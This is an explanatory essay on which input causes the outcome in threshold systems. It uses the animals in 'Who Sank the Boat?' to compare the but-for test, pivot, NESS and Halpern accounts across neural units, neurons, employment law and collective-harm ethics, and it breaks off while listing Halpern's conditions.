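# Which input caused it? Explaining units and systems that act when a sum crosses a threshold

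## The threshold unit and the boat that sank

A threshold system adds up its inputs and acts when the sum reaches a fixed limit. A boat sinks when it carries too much weight, a motion passes when enough members vote for it, and a nerve cell fires when enough signals reach it. Barbosa (2016), in *Information Integration from Distributed Threshold-Based Interactions*, treats the brain as the prime example, since each neuron fires only when its combined inputs reach its threshold. Because many inputs contribute to a single yes-or-no outcome, it is unclear which of them, if any, caused the outcome. Philosophers, lawyers, neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks have all faced this problem.

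The problem is also the plot of Pamela Allen's *Who Sank the Boat?* (1982), a picture book for children aged three to six. A cow, a donkey, a pig, a sheep and a mouse decide, "for no particular reason", to go for a row in the bay. The cow gets into one end of the boat and the donkey into the other to balance it. The pig and the sheep sit opposite each other. Then the mouse leaps in and the boat sinks. NRICH's *Who Sank the Boat?*, a page on using the book to teach mathematics, suggests asking the class whether five mice would sink the boat, or five donkeys. This is a good question because it turns attention from the animal that boarded last to the total weight.

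In this example, whether a boat sinks depends only on the total weight aboard, not on how it is balanced. The cow weighs 5, the donkey 4, the pig 3, the sheep 2 and the mouse 1. They board in that order, so the load rises from 5 to 9, 12, 14 and finally 15. The *tight boat* sinks at a load of 15, when the mouse boards. The *weak boat* sinks at 9, when the donkey boards. Five mice would sink neither boat, and five donkeys would sink both.

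### The unit as a formula

A threshold unit is anything that follows this rule:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each x is 1 if its input is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is the weight of that input. The weighted sum is the load, and θ (theta) is the threshold. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a unit of this kind in 1943 as a simplified nerve cell. If the rule used ">" instead of "≥", so that the load had to exceed the threshold, the tight boat would float with all five animals aboard.

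Weights can be negative. If a float strapped to the hull takes 2 off the load, the tight boat carries all five passengers at 13. Neuroscientists call an input with a negative weight inhibitory and one with a positive weight excitatory. In the McCulloch–Pitts version, a single active inhibitory input blocked the output entirely, whereas in the formula above it only subtracts from the sum.

Engineers usually move the threshold to the other side of the inequality, so the output is 1 if the weighted sum plus b is at least 0, where b = −θ. They call b the *bias* of the artificial neuron. The tight boat has a bias of −15 and the weak boat has a bias of −9. In this form, the threshold looks like one more input that is always 1 and has a large negative weight.

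### Inputs that arrive over time

The formula has no clock in it. A nerve cell receives its inputs at different moments, and the standard simple model of one, the integrate-and-fire unit, therefore keeps a running load. At each time step it does four things:

1. Leak: multiply the old load by a factor β between 0 and 1.
2. Add: add the weighted inputs that have just arrived.
3. Compare: if the load is now at least θ, fire a spike.
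4. Reset: after a spike, bring the load back down.

Models differ in whether the load leaks and how it resets after a spike. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, set β to 1, which means no leak, and reset the load to zero. *Tutorial 3* in the manual for snnTorch, a software library, includes a leak and subtracts the threshold instead. If a load of 17 crosses a threshold of 15, resetting to zero discards the extra 2, while subtracting the threshold carries it over towards the next spike. A boat is the simplest case, with no leak and no second spike.

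The leak comes from the physics of the cell. As Eshraghian recounts in *Tutorial 2*, Louis Lapicque stimulated a frog's nerve with brief electrical pulses in 1907 and found that its membrane behaved much like a capacitor that loses charge. The load here is a voltage, which decays exponentially towards its resting value without new input. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter of the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, gives the time constant of that decay as around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. About 90% of an input's effect therefore remains after one millisecond and about 37% after ten, so the timing of the inputs can determine whether the cell fires.

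Real neurons also need many inputs to fire. In *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues put the effect of one excitatory spike at about 1 millivolt and the threshold at 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, and estimate that some 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window to trigger one output spike. A single input therefore supplies a smaller share of what the cell needs to fire than the mouse does of the weight needed to sink the tight boat.

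The model simplifies how inputs combine. Gershman Lab's *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes linear summation as a reasonably good approximation, but notes studies in which the combined effect of inputs was smaller or larger than the sum of their separate effects. In those cases, an input has no fixed weight because its effect depends on which other inputs are active.

### Units that respond by degrees

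Most units in today's artificial networks have graded outputs rather than all-or-nothing ones. The simplest graded unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its output is max(0, load − θ), which is zero up to the threshold θ and equals the excess above it. A boat that worked this way would never sink outright, but would take on one bucket of water for every unit of load above 9. With all five animals aboard, it would take on 6 buckets. Without the mouse it would take on 5, and without the cow only 1. Each passenger therefore affects the amount of water, even though removing any one of them would not stop the weak boat from sinking. Below the threshold, both kinds of unit output zero, and a small extra input changes nothing.

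Language models have moved further from the step. The original transformer, the network design behind these models, used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, a similar but smooth function, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). By 2026 the most widely adopted gated version was SwiGLU, used in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, according to *Prox* (2026). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) surveyed widely used models and found that the vast majority used smooth functions.

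A "threshold" inside a language model is usually a smooth bend rather than a sharp corner. SwiGLU contains a curve called Swish, which is x × sigmoid(kx), where x is the load minus the threshold. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and k sets how steep it is. With k = 1, a load one unit above the threshold gives 0.73, and a load one unit below gives −0.27, where a ReLU would give 0. As k grows, the sigmoid approaches a step and Swish approaches a ReLU. SwiGLU also multiplies the result by a second weighted sum of the same inputs, so how much one input matters depends on the others.

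The step and the ramp are still closely related, because the output of an all-or-nothing unit, averaged over time, is a ReLU. *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) explains why this holds for units without leak that reset by subtraction. If we add up the update rule over many steps, all the input has either gone out as spikes or remains as leftover load. The leftover is always less than the threshold, so its share of the average shrinks to zero. For example, a unit with θ = 15 that receives 3 per step fires on every fifth step, and if each spike counts as 15, its average output is 3. If the net input is negative, the unit never fires and its average output is 0.

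### The but-for test

The most common test of causation is counterfactual. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. An input to a threshold unit passes this but-for test if the outcome would not have occurred without that input, with all else the same. Researchers can run the test on artificial networks by patching, which means replacing one internal value with its value from another run.

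For a threshold unit with positive weights the result follows from one line of algebra. Let L be the load with every input present, and suppose the outcome occurred, so that L ≥ θ. Take away one input of weight w and leave the rest alone. The load is now L − w, and the outcome fails exactly when

L − w < θ, which is the same as w > L − θ.

The right-hand side, L − θ, is the surplus, the amount by which the load exceeds the threshold. An input passes exactly when it weighs more than the surplus. Since the surplus is the same for every input, if the lightest input passes, all the others do too.

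In the tight boat the surplus is 0, and all five animals weigh more than that. The boat would have floated without the mouse, at 14, and it would equally have floated without the cow, at 10. So the mouse's being necessary is no reason to single it out. Moving the threshold while keeping the same five passengers aboard gives the whole range of cases:

| Boat sinks at | Surplus | Who passes the but-for test |
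|---|---|---|
| 15 (tight boat) | 0 | cow, donkey, pig, sheep, mouse |
| 14 | 1 | cow, donkey, pig, sheep |
| 13 | 2 | cow, donkey, pig |
| 12 | 3 | cow, donkey |
| 11 | 4 | cow |
| 10 | 5 | nobody |
| 9 (weak boat) | 6 | nobody |

At any threshold where only one animal passes the test, that animal is the cow, never the mouse. Anyone who says the mouse in particular sank the tight boat must be relying on something other than necessity, most likely the order of boarding, which is not in the algebra.

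The bottom rows show the opposite problem. With all five animals aboard the weak boat, the surplus of 6 is more than any one of them weighs, so the boat would still have sunk if any one had stayed ashore. This is overdetermination: the total exceeds the threshold by so much that no single input passes the but-for test, even though the inputs together plainly caused the outcome. A group can still pass the test, since without the cow and the sheep the load is 8 and the weak boat floats.

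"With all five aboard" is an important qualification. When the animals board one at a time, the weak boat sinks when the donkey boards, with a load of exactly 9 and no surplus, and at that moment both the cow and the donkey pass the test. Without the cow, and with the others boarding in the same order, the load climbs through 4 and 7 to 9, and the boat sinks when the sheep boards. The cow was therefore necessary for the boat to sink when it did, but the boat would have sunk that morning anyway.

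Removing an inhibitory input raises the load, so an inhibitory input can never be necessary for a spike. It can be necessary to keep the unit silent, just as the float was necessary to keep the tight boat from sinking.

### Cause, contribution and blame

Someone who asks who sank the boat may want to know what caused the sinking, how much each passenger contributed to it, or who is to blame. People often confuse these questions, but they can have different answers. In the tight boat, the mouse was as necessary to the sinking as the cow, though it contributed only a fifth as much weight. It might deserve most of the blame if it alone could see the water at the rail, or none if the others had called it aboard. Blame depends on what the passengers knew and what they owed each other, which can't be worked out from their weights. The question of blame doesn't arise for the inputs to a nerve cell,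 because they have no knowledge or obligations.

Cause and contribution are easier to confuse because technical work on both is called explanation. Kar and colleagues trained small integrate-and-fire networks to recognise handwritten digits, then looked for minimal sets of pixels, which were enough to determine the network's answer but would not be if any pixel were removed. They compared these sets with the output of SHAP, a popular method that assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to the result. A minimal set cannot include a completely irrelevant pixel, and they report that SHAP offers no such guarantee. This is a real advantage, but the two methods provide different information. A minimal set does not show how much each pixel contributed, and even a perfectly accurate list of contributions would not identify a set of pixels sufficient for the answer.

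The boat also resembles an older puzzle, the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a million grains make one. The word "heap" appears to have no sharp boundary, so no grain is the one that crosses it. The tight boat does have an observable boundary, since it floats at 14 and sinks at 15. Some philosophers hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary too, but that nobody can know where it is. If they are right, the heap is a threshold case with an unknown θ, and the question of which grain to credit arises only in that case. Noise, such as waves or random fluctuations in a cell's voltage, does not remove a threshold. It makes it hard to predict when the sum will cross, but the sum still crosses at a definite moment.

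### Why knowing everything is not enough

Many disputes about causes can be settled with more information, but this one remains even though every weight, the threshold and the order of boarding are already known. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *What caused what?* about AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at the board game Go: one can record all its parameters and every state it passes through and still not know what caused a particular move.

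Albantakis and colleagues analyze simple units, such as one with two inputs of weight 1, both present, and an output of 1. If the threshold is 2, the unit needs both inputs, like a tight boat with two passengers. If the threshold is 1, either input would have been enough, as either passenger would be in a weak boat. The same events occur in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the threshold. Even when the threshold is known, theories of causation disagree. For the unit that needed only one input, Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the cause is one input or the other and that nothing determines which. On Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's rival account, each input is a cause.

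No measurement could decide between these verdicts. They differ because Albantakis and colleagues allow an event at most one cause, which may be a group, while Halpern and Pearl set no such limit. The limit creates a problem for larger units. If a unit has a threshold of 3 and four equal inputs, all active, the cause according to Albantakis and colleagues is a group of three inputs, but their theory doesn't determine which of the four possible groups it is. Reaching a verdict from the facts requires a rule, and people have proposed several.

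Most answers to the question of what sank the boat are of four kinds. The first is that the cause is the pivot, the input that takes the load from below the threshold to the threshold or above. This is the mouse in the tight boat and the donkey in the weak one, as in the proverb of the last feather. The second is that every member of a minimal sufficient set is a cause, where such a set is a group that is enough for the outcome but would not be if any member left. All five animals are then causes in the tight boat, as are, for instance, the cow and the donkey in the weak one. The third is that each passenger has a share in causing the sinking, either equal or in proportion to weight. The fourth is that the cause is the total load, or the threshold it met, and no one passenger sank the boat.

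## The last input as the cause

The image of the last feather appears in a seventeenth-century dispute about free will between the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the bishop John Bramhall. The Marquess of Newcastle, a Royalist commander in exile, invited both men to a discussion at his house in Paris, as Chappell recounts in *Hobbes and Bramhall on Liberty and Necessity*. According to the preface to *The Works of the Most Reverend Father in God, John Bramhall*, Bramhall then wrote out his side in 1645. He sent it to Newcastle to pass on to Hobbes, whose reply was published in 1654.

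Bramhall had argued that if anything fixes people's choices in advance, they have no true liberty. His list of things that might do so included the last dictate of the understanding, the final judgement a person reaches before acting. Hobbes answered that this judgement is "not properly the whole cause, but the last part of it". He wrote that it still produces the act necessarily, just as "the last feather may be said to break a horse's back" when the load already there needs only one more feather to break it.

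Hobbes treated the feather as only part of the cause, unlike in the proverb. He defined the whole cause of an event as everything that contributes to it, such that the event could not happen if any one thing were missing. By this definition, all five passengers in the tight boat are part of the whole cause of its sinking. The mouse sinks the boat only because a load of 14 is already aboard, just as a single feather does nothing to an unloaded horse. Crediting the mouse alone requires a further argument.

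### Explaining a change

The best argument for treating the last input as the cause is that we need to explain why the boat went from floating to sinking, not why a boat with five animals in it is under water. The cow, the donkey, the pig and the sheep were all aboard while the boat was still afloat, and their weights did not change when the mouse jumped in. Only the mouse's arrival was new, so only that can explain the change.

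John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference. If an outcome occurs in one case but not in another, and the cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. The but-for test also relies on differences, but it compares the loaded boat with five imaginary boats, each missing one passenger, while the argument from change compares the boat only with itself a moment ago.

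This gives the pivot a real advantage, which is that there is only one of it. Write S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on for the load after each arrival. The pivot is the passenger k for whom

Sₖ₋₁ < θ ≤ Sₖ.

If all the weights are positive and the passengers board one at a time, the load only rises, so it crosses the threshold at most once. Every sinking therefore has exactly one pivot, even in overdetermined cases such as the weak boat with all five aboard, where no passenger passes the but-for test.

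The last thing to change need not be a passenger, so the argument from change has a consequence that its supporters may not want. Suppose all five animals are in the tight boat, and the float strapped to its hull keeps it afloat. If the strap breaks, the load rises to 15 and the boat sinks. The argument then implies that the loss of the float sank the boat and that none of the animals did.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished a *triggering cause*, which explains why something happens now, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why the system was set up so that the trigger would have that effect. When a room cools and the furnace comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the furnace is a structuring cause. Both explanations are true, and a person who asks why the furnace came on may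 want either.

In the tight boat, the mouse's arrival is the triggering cause. The builder's decision to give the hull low sides is a structuring cause, and it seems natural to count the boarding of the other four animals as one too, since it brought the boat to the point where one more unit would sink it. But the comparison with the furnace is imperfect, because cooling a room and wiring a thermostat are different kinds of event and could not swap roles. The cow and the mouse both add weight, and whichever of them boards last is the trigger. So Dretske's distinction describes two roles, and in a threshold system the order of arrival alone can determine which input has each role.

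Many philosophers would say that picking out the trigger depends more on our interests than on causation. *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, by Bebb and Beebee, discusses a forest fire that needed both a lightning strike and oxygen. In the example, lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is not, so scientists watching from there would supposedly blame the oxygen, while forest rangers would blame the lightning. The paper also quotes David Lewis, who wrote that he had nothing to say about such "principles of invidious discrimination" and wanted to know only what makes something one of the causes.

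Which animal boarded last, and is therefore the pivot, is a physical fact that observers from Venus would agree about. They might still dispute whether that animal deserves more credit for the sinking than the first to board. The argument from change supports giving it more credit only if the question was about the moment of sinking.

### The last straw in employment law

English employment law is a practical test of this idea, because judges have had to decide what a last straw must add. An employee who resigns over an employer's serious breach of contract can claim *constructive dismissal*, meaning that the resignation counts as a dismissal. Employment contracts contain an implied term that the employer will not, without proper cause, act in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage the trust between them. A series of small acts can together breach that term, and lawyers call the point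 at which this happens the *Malik threshold*, after the case usually cited for the implied term.

The leading decision on last straws is Omilaju v Waltham Forest (2004). Omilaju worked in Waltham Forest council's housing department and had brought five sets of legal proceedings against the council, according to Personnel Today's *Omilaju v Waltham Forest LBC, Court of Appeal, 11 November 2004*. When the council refused to pay his full salary for the time he spent at the hearing, he resigned and called the refusal the last straw.

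The Court of Appeal ruled against Omilaju. It held that the final act must contribute something to the breach, although what it adds may be "relatively insignificant", as Camp (2004) reports in *Employment Law*. The act need not be a breach in itself, resemble the earlier acts, or even be unreasonable. But an "entirely innocuous" act cannot be a last straw, even if the employee is sincerely hurt by it, because the court judges its effect objectively. The tribunal that first heard the case had found that the council acted reasonably and in line with his contract.

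The same is true of the boat. The load goes from 14 to 15 only if the passenger who boards weighs 1. An innocuous act is an input with a weight of zero, like a passenger who weighs nothing, so it can't be the pivot even if it arrives last.

Kaur v Leeds Teaching Hospitals (2018) addressed the harder question of what happens when the load has already crossed the threshold and the employee has stayed. An employee who carries on after a breach may *affirm* the contract, and so lose the right to resign over that breach. One appeal judge had held that affirmation "emptied the scales", which in an integrate-and-fire unit would be a reset to zero. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a later act in the same series revives the right to rely on everything that came before. Such an act does not "land in an empty scale", in the words quoted by Littleton Chambers' *David Reade KC and Nicholas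 Siddall Succeed in an Important Appeal* (2018), a note from the barristers on the winning side.

Kaur resigned after a disciplinary process over an altercation with a colleague. Mondaq's *Disciplinary process was not a last straw entitling the employee to resign* explains that she also lost, because her employer had handled the process properly and so the process added nothing to her case.

Past conduct does not obviously count for less as time passes either. Littleton Chambers warned that employees could now rely on conduct from many years earlier, and a more recent case somewhat fits that description. Marshall, a lorry driver, resigned in December 2023 and relied partly on two safety incidents from 2017. His employer had recently sent another driver along to check on his work. The tribunal dismissed his claim, reasoning that the check was not a serious breach by itself and so could not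 revive the older incidents. In *James Marshall v McPherson Limited*, Haldane (2025) held that this was the wrong test, since the last act has only to contribute, "however slightly", to a breach made up of the whole series. She sent the case to a new tribunal.

So judges look for the breach in the whole series of acts, not in the last straw alone. In Kaur the court set out five questions for tribunals. To answer the first, the tribunal must identify the employer's most recent act that triggered the resignation, which is the pivot. If that act was not a serious enough breach by itself, the tribunal must ask whether it was part of a course of conduct that was, and then whether the employee resigned at least partly in response to that cumulative breach. The last act allows the employee to claim, but the employer is liable for the whole series. Camp goes further and describes "last straw" as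 just a label for the most recent act in the series.

The case of Williams, who worked at a Welsh primary school, shows that the trigger for a resignation can be separate from the breach of contract. The tribunal dismissed his claim because the incident that finally made him resign was innocuous. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed the decision in 2020 because earlier conduct had already crossed the Malik threshold, Williams had not affirmed the contract, and that conduct was part of why he left. His barrister, in Parklane Plowden's *The Scope of the Last Straw Doctrine* (2020), describes two camel's backs, the trust on which the contract depends and the employee's resolve to stay, and points out that they need not break at the same time. They behave like two threshold units that receive the same inputs with different weights, and the final incident had zero weight in the legal sum but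 enough in Williams's own to make him resign.

### The chance of being the pivot

Judges consider a series after it has ended. In ethics, the pivotal input matters most to people who have not yet acted and do not know where in the series their act will fall.

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, imagine 51 people who each shovel garden waste into a lake until the water drowns Robinson, who lives on an island there. If the waste of 50 people was enough to drown him, Tom, one of the 51, can say that his waste made no difference. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the general form of this excuse the inefficacy argument. According to this argument, since one act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from that act. The same reasoning seems to excuse any single drive in a petrol car or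 purchase of meat from a large supplier.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) contains the best-known reply. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in lots of 25 and places a new order each time 25 have sold. Twenty-four of every 25 customers have no effect on the orders at all. The remaining customer triggers an order for 25 more chickens. A customer who has no idea how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of being that person, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is

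(24/25 × 0) + (1/25 × 25) = 1 chicken.

This is also the average effect, since 25 customers lead to an order for 25 chickens. Larger lots do not change the answer. If the butcher ordered 1,000 at a time, each customer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for 1,000 chickens.

The two numbers agree because of a general fact about sums. Let O(n) be the number of chickens reordered after n sales. One more sale changes the order by O(n + 1) − O(n). When we add these changes from n = 0 to n = 24, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving O(25) − O(0), which is 25. Dividing by the 25 possible positions gives an average of 1 chicken per sale. The cancellation works for any ordering policy, but dividing by 25 treats every position as equally likely, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

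Mark Budolfson's *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) argues against the claim that a purchase's expected effect equals the average effect. Shops overstock and throw away what they don't sell, and producers several steps up the supply chain respond only to large changes. A customer may therefore have good reason to think that sales are far from any point at which someone would change an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager cuts the weekly order by 25 chickens only if sales fall below 950, and that the chance of one customer's purchase making the difference between 949 and 950 is 1 in 10,000. The expected effect is then 25/10,000, or 0.0025 chickens, which is 1/400 of the average.

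Barry and Øverland see the same problem in an estimate by John Nolt, who divided the total harm from American carbon emissions by the number of Americans and concluded that each is responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. They object that any one American could vanish without saving those two people. Nolt's figure is an average, which matches the expected effect of one person only if the chance of being the pivot is large enough. They allow that the chance might be large enough for some harms, and cite John Broome's claim that a lifetime's emissions in a rich country, about 800 tonnes, very probably make a difference to some harm.

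A defender of Kagan can reply that slack moves the thresholds without removing them. A manager who ignores a fall of 50 in weekly sales will be throwing away 50 extra chickens a week, and sooner or later will cut the order by something like 50. If orders change less often, each change has to be larger. This seems right, so the figure of 0.0025 is probably too low for a customer who knows nothing about the shop. But the equality does not hold for every customer, because someone with solid evidence that sales are in the middle of a wide band has a smaller expected effect than the average. The size of the expected effect therefore depends on how the supply chain works and on what the customer knows about it.

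In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky objects that some collective harms have no pivot. If enough people take a shortcut across a lawn, they ruin it, but perhaps no single crossing turns a good lawn into a ruined one. Kagan had argued that a trigger must exist even in cases like this, because an observer asked after each step whether things were worse than at the start would have to change their answer at some step. Nefsky replies that this step may not mark any real change in the harm, because the boundary is vague. If there is no pivot, nobody has any chance of being the pivot, and Kagan's calculation, which relies on that chance, fails. Her objection is serious for lawns and mild pains, but it doesn't apply to boats, votes or crates of chickens, which do have thresholds.

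Gunnemyr tries to defeat the inefficacy argument without needing a pivot. On his account, an act can bring a harm closer to happening without deciding whether it happens, and this is enough to give a person a reason against the act, provided that the harm might or might not occur. When the cow steps into the empty tight boat, the boat goes from 15 short of sinking to 10 short. The account answers Tom's excuse and also covers the lawn. It gives no special status to the last input, because every passenger moves the load towards the threshold and the cow moves it furthest.

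Kagan's argument gives little support for crediting the mouse either. It relies on some customer triggering the order, but under it all customers who know equally little about their place in the count have the same expected effect.

### Changing the order

The most damaging objection to crediting the pivot is that the pivot depends on the boarding order. If the mouse boards the tight boat first and the cow boards last, the cow is the pivot. The boat and the animals' weights are unchanged, and the boat still sinks under a load of 15. Each of the five animals comes last in 24 of the 120 possible orders.

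The weak boat is stranger, because it sinks before everyone has boarded, yet any of the five can be the pivot:

| Boarding order | Load after each arrival | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| cow, donkey | 5, 9 | donkey |
| donkey, cow | 4, 9 | cow |
| cow, sheep, mouse, pig | 5, 7, 8, 11 | pig |
| pig, donkey, sheep | 3, 7, 9 | sheep |
| cow, pig, mouse | 5, 8, 9 | mouse |

If the cause of the sinking depended only on an animal and its weight, changing the order would not change which animal was the cause. One response is to average over all possible orders, which gives each animal a share of the credit instead of singling out the pivot.

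Sometimes inputs arrive together, so none of them is last. If the cow and the donkey step into the weak boat at the same moment, the load goes from 0 to 9 in one move, and neither animal is the pivot. We could treat the pair as a single input of weight 9, but that wouldn't single out either animal. Similarly, if a motion needs five votes, the fifth person to say yes in a roll call is the pivot, but a show of hands has no pivot, even when the same people vote the same way. The basic formula for a threshold unit also adds all its inputs at once, so a unit that works this way has no pivot.

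A defender of the pivot can accept every one of these examples. "Why did the boat sink just then?" is a question about order, so its answer ought to change when the order changes. The winner of a race also depends on the order in which the runners finish, and nobody objects to that. Order can also matter a great deal in practice. When the load is 14, the cow is already aboard, and the only boarding a person on the jetty can still prevent is the mouse's.

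Order can even determine whether someone is a cause at all. In another version of the story about the lake, Barry and Øverland have Tom add his waste after the flood has already drowned Robinson. No chain of events connects that waste to the death, and they find little reason for Tom to hold back. The pig, the sheep and the mouse are in the same position if they climb into the weak boat after it has sunk under the cow and the donkey. This is a good reason to excuse passengers who board after the boat sinks, but not to single out one of those who boarded before.

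The reply works, but it limits what the pivot can explain. Keeping the donkey out of the weak boat, like keeping the cow out, would only have delayed the sinking until the sheep boarded. Similarly, a neuron that loses the input that would have made it fire will often fire a little later anyway. The donkey explains why the weak boat sank when it did, but not why it sank at all. In the tight boat, all five passengers were equally necessary for the sinking, and the mouse differed from the others only in determining when it happened.

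## Every member of a sufficient set as a cause

A water-clock measures time by letting water run out of a vessel. In *On Despising Death*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that the clock is emptied by all the water that ran out earlier, not by the last drop. He was trying to ease Lucilius's fear of death. He argued that people lose a little of their lives every day, so the final hour "merely of itself completes the death-process".

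A water-clock is like the tight boat because it is empty only when every drop has gone. The weak boat is a harder case because, when all five animals are aboard, none of them passes the but-for test. We can call them causes only under a rule that lets something be a cause even if the outcome would have occurred without it.

### Wright's test

The American legal scholar Richard Wright set out such a rule in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). On his test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An element is necessary if the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it. An input to a threshold unit is therefore a cause if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

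In Wright's example, seven defendants each discharge one unit of pollution into a stream, and five units are enough to cause the injury. If any one defendant had discharged nothing, six units would have remained, so none of the discharges passes the but-for test. Wright's test requires only that a discharge be necessary to some group of discharges that is sufficient for the injury. Any five form such a group, and each of the five is necessary to it because four units would not be enough. All seven discharges are therefore causes.

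The UK Supreme Court decided a dispute of this kind over Covid-19 insurance claims. Many businesses had insurance against losses that followed cases of a notifiable disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. When the government closed businesses across the country in March 2020, insurers refused to pay, arguing that the government would have ordered the closures even if there had been no cases near the policyholder. In *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) accepted that this was probably true of any one area, but noted that about 20 circles with a 25-mile radius would cover England. If we applied the insurers' argument to each circle, we would have to conclude that no circle's cases caused the closures.

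The judges compared this with 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it "absurd" to conclude that nobody's actions destroyed the bus. Each push also counts as a cause under Wright's test because, if 13 people were needed, each of the 20 belongs to many groups of exactly 13, and any such group would be too small without that person.

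Hamblen and Leggatt held that cases inside the circle could count as causes of the closures even though the closures would have happened without them. One insurer proposed weighing all the cases inside the circle against all those outside, which would nearly always have favoured the insurer. The judges rejected this too, because the closure of a business was a single loss that nobody could divide among cases, and nothing in the policies justified requiring a particular share of the cases, whether 50%, 40% or 30%, to fall inside the circle.

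Hamblen and Leggatt did not fully agree with Wright, who had argued in 2011 that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood contributes to the damage, since a flood made up entirely of teaspoonfuls would otherwise have no cause. He thought people who resist this are judging that the person with the teaspoon should not be liable. Hamblen and Leggatt objected to his treating causation as purely a question of fact. In their view, whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause depends on the context, which in this case was what the insurers had agreed to cover.

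The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a similar view of elections in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999). He compared votes for and against a candidate to forces that add up, pushing in opposite directions. On this account, people who vote for the winner share in causing the victory even if the winner would have won without them. This answers the common argument for staying at home because one vote almost never decides an election.

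### The weak boat

To apply Wright's test to the weak boat, suppose that ropes hold it up until all five animals are aboard and then someone lets go. Without the ropes, it would sink under the cow and the donkey before the others arrived. The table lists every minimal sufficient set and every minimal *blocking set*. A blocking set is a group of animals whose removal would have kept the boat afloat, and it is minimal if removing only some of them would not have been enough.

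| Minimal sufficient set | Its load | Minimal blocking set | Load left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow, donkey | 9 | cow, donkey | 6 |
| cow, pig, sheep | 10 | cow, pig | 7 |
| cow, pig, mouse | 9 | cow, sheep | 8 |
| donkey, pig, sheep | 9 | donkey, pig | 8 |
| | | donkey, sheep, mouse | 8 |

Every animal appears in at least one minimal sufficient set, so all five are causes. Even the mouse counts, because the cow and the pig together weigh 8 and the mouse brings them to 9. In general, an input of weight w belongs to a minimal sufficient set exactly when some group of the other active inputs has a load in this range:

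θ − w ≤ load < θ.

That group is not enough by itself, but becomes enough when the input joins it.

An animal can be aboard and still fail this test. If the boat sinks at 14, the mouse is a cause only if some group of the other animals weighs exactly 13. All four of them together weigh 14, and the next heaviest group weighs 12, so no such group exists. The only minimal sufficient set is the cow, the donkey, the pig and the sheep, so the mouse is not a cause, although it weighs as much as it did before. Wright's test therefore differs from Goldman's comparison with forces, at least if that comparison is taken literally, because the mouse is still pushing the boat down. This difference does not arise in an election where every vote has the same weight.

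Whether the mouse is a cause also depends on what we count as one input. Suppose 14 more mice replace the four larger animals. The load is still 15, but now any 14 of the 15 mice are just enough, so every mouse is a cause. The original mouse became one only because the rest of the weight was divided into smaller pieces. Anyone who uses Wright's test therefore needs a reason for dividing the inputs in a particular way. In the insurance case, the judges found their reason in the policies, which they read as treating each person's illness as a separate event.

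### Deriving one list from the other

The two lists in the table contain the same information. If we take a group of animals off the boat and some sufficient set remains aboard, the boat still sinks. If the group includes at least one member of every sufficient set, no sufficient set remains and the boat floats. So a blocking set is any group that includes at least one member of each minimal sufficient set.

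We can use this to find the blocking sets without weighing anything. The cow is in every minimal sufficient set except the set of donkey, pig and sheep, so removing the cow and any one of those three keeps the boat afloat. This gives three blocking sets, which are cow and donkey, cow and pig, and cow and sheep. If the cow stays aboard, we have to remove the donkey to break up the pair of cow and donkey. We must also break up the sets of cow, pig and sheep and of cow, pig and mouse, either by removing the pig or by removing both the sheep and the mouse. This gives the last two blocking sets, donkey and pig, and donkey, sheep and mouse.

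The same procedure works in reverse, because a group is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one member of every blocking set. If a group had no member in some blocking set, that whole set could stay ashore while the group boarded, and the boat would float.

Any animal on one list is therefore also on the other. The mouse, for example, is in the sufficient set of cow, pig and mouse. If the mouse and everyone outside that set leave the boat, only the cow and the pig remain, at 8, and the boat floats. The animals that left, donkey, sheep and mouse, therefore form a blocking set. Any smaller blocking set among them must still include the mouse, since otherwise the cow, the pig and the mouse would all be aboard and the boat would sink. The same argument works for any input, so the two lists always contain the same individual inputs and differ only in how those inputs are grouped.

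### Halpern's definition

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked on a formal definition of an *actual cause*, meaning what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, state his 2015 version as three conditions. A set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if:

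1. The variables had those values, and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing their values would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held fixed at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

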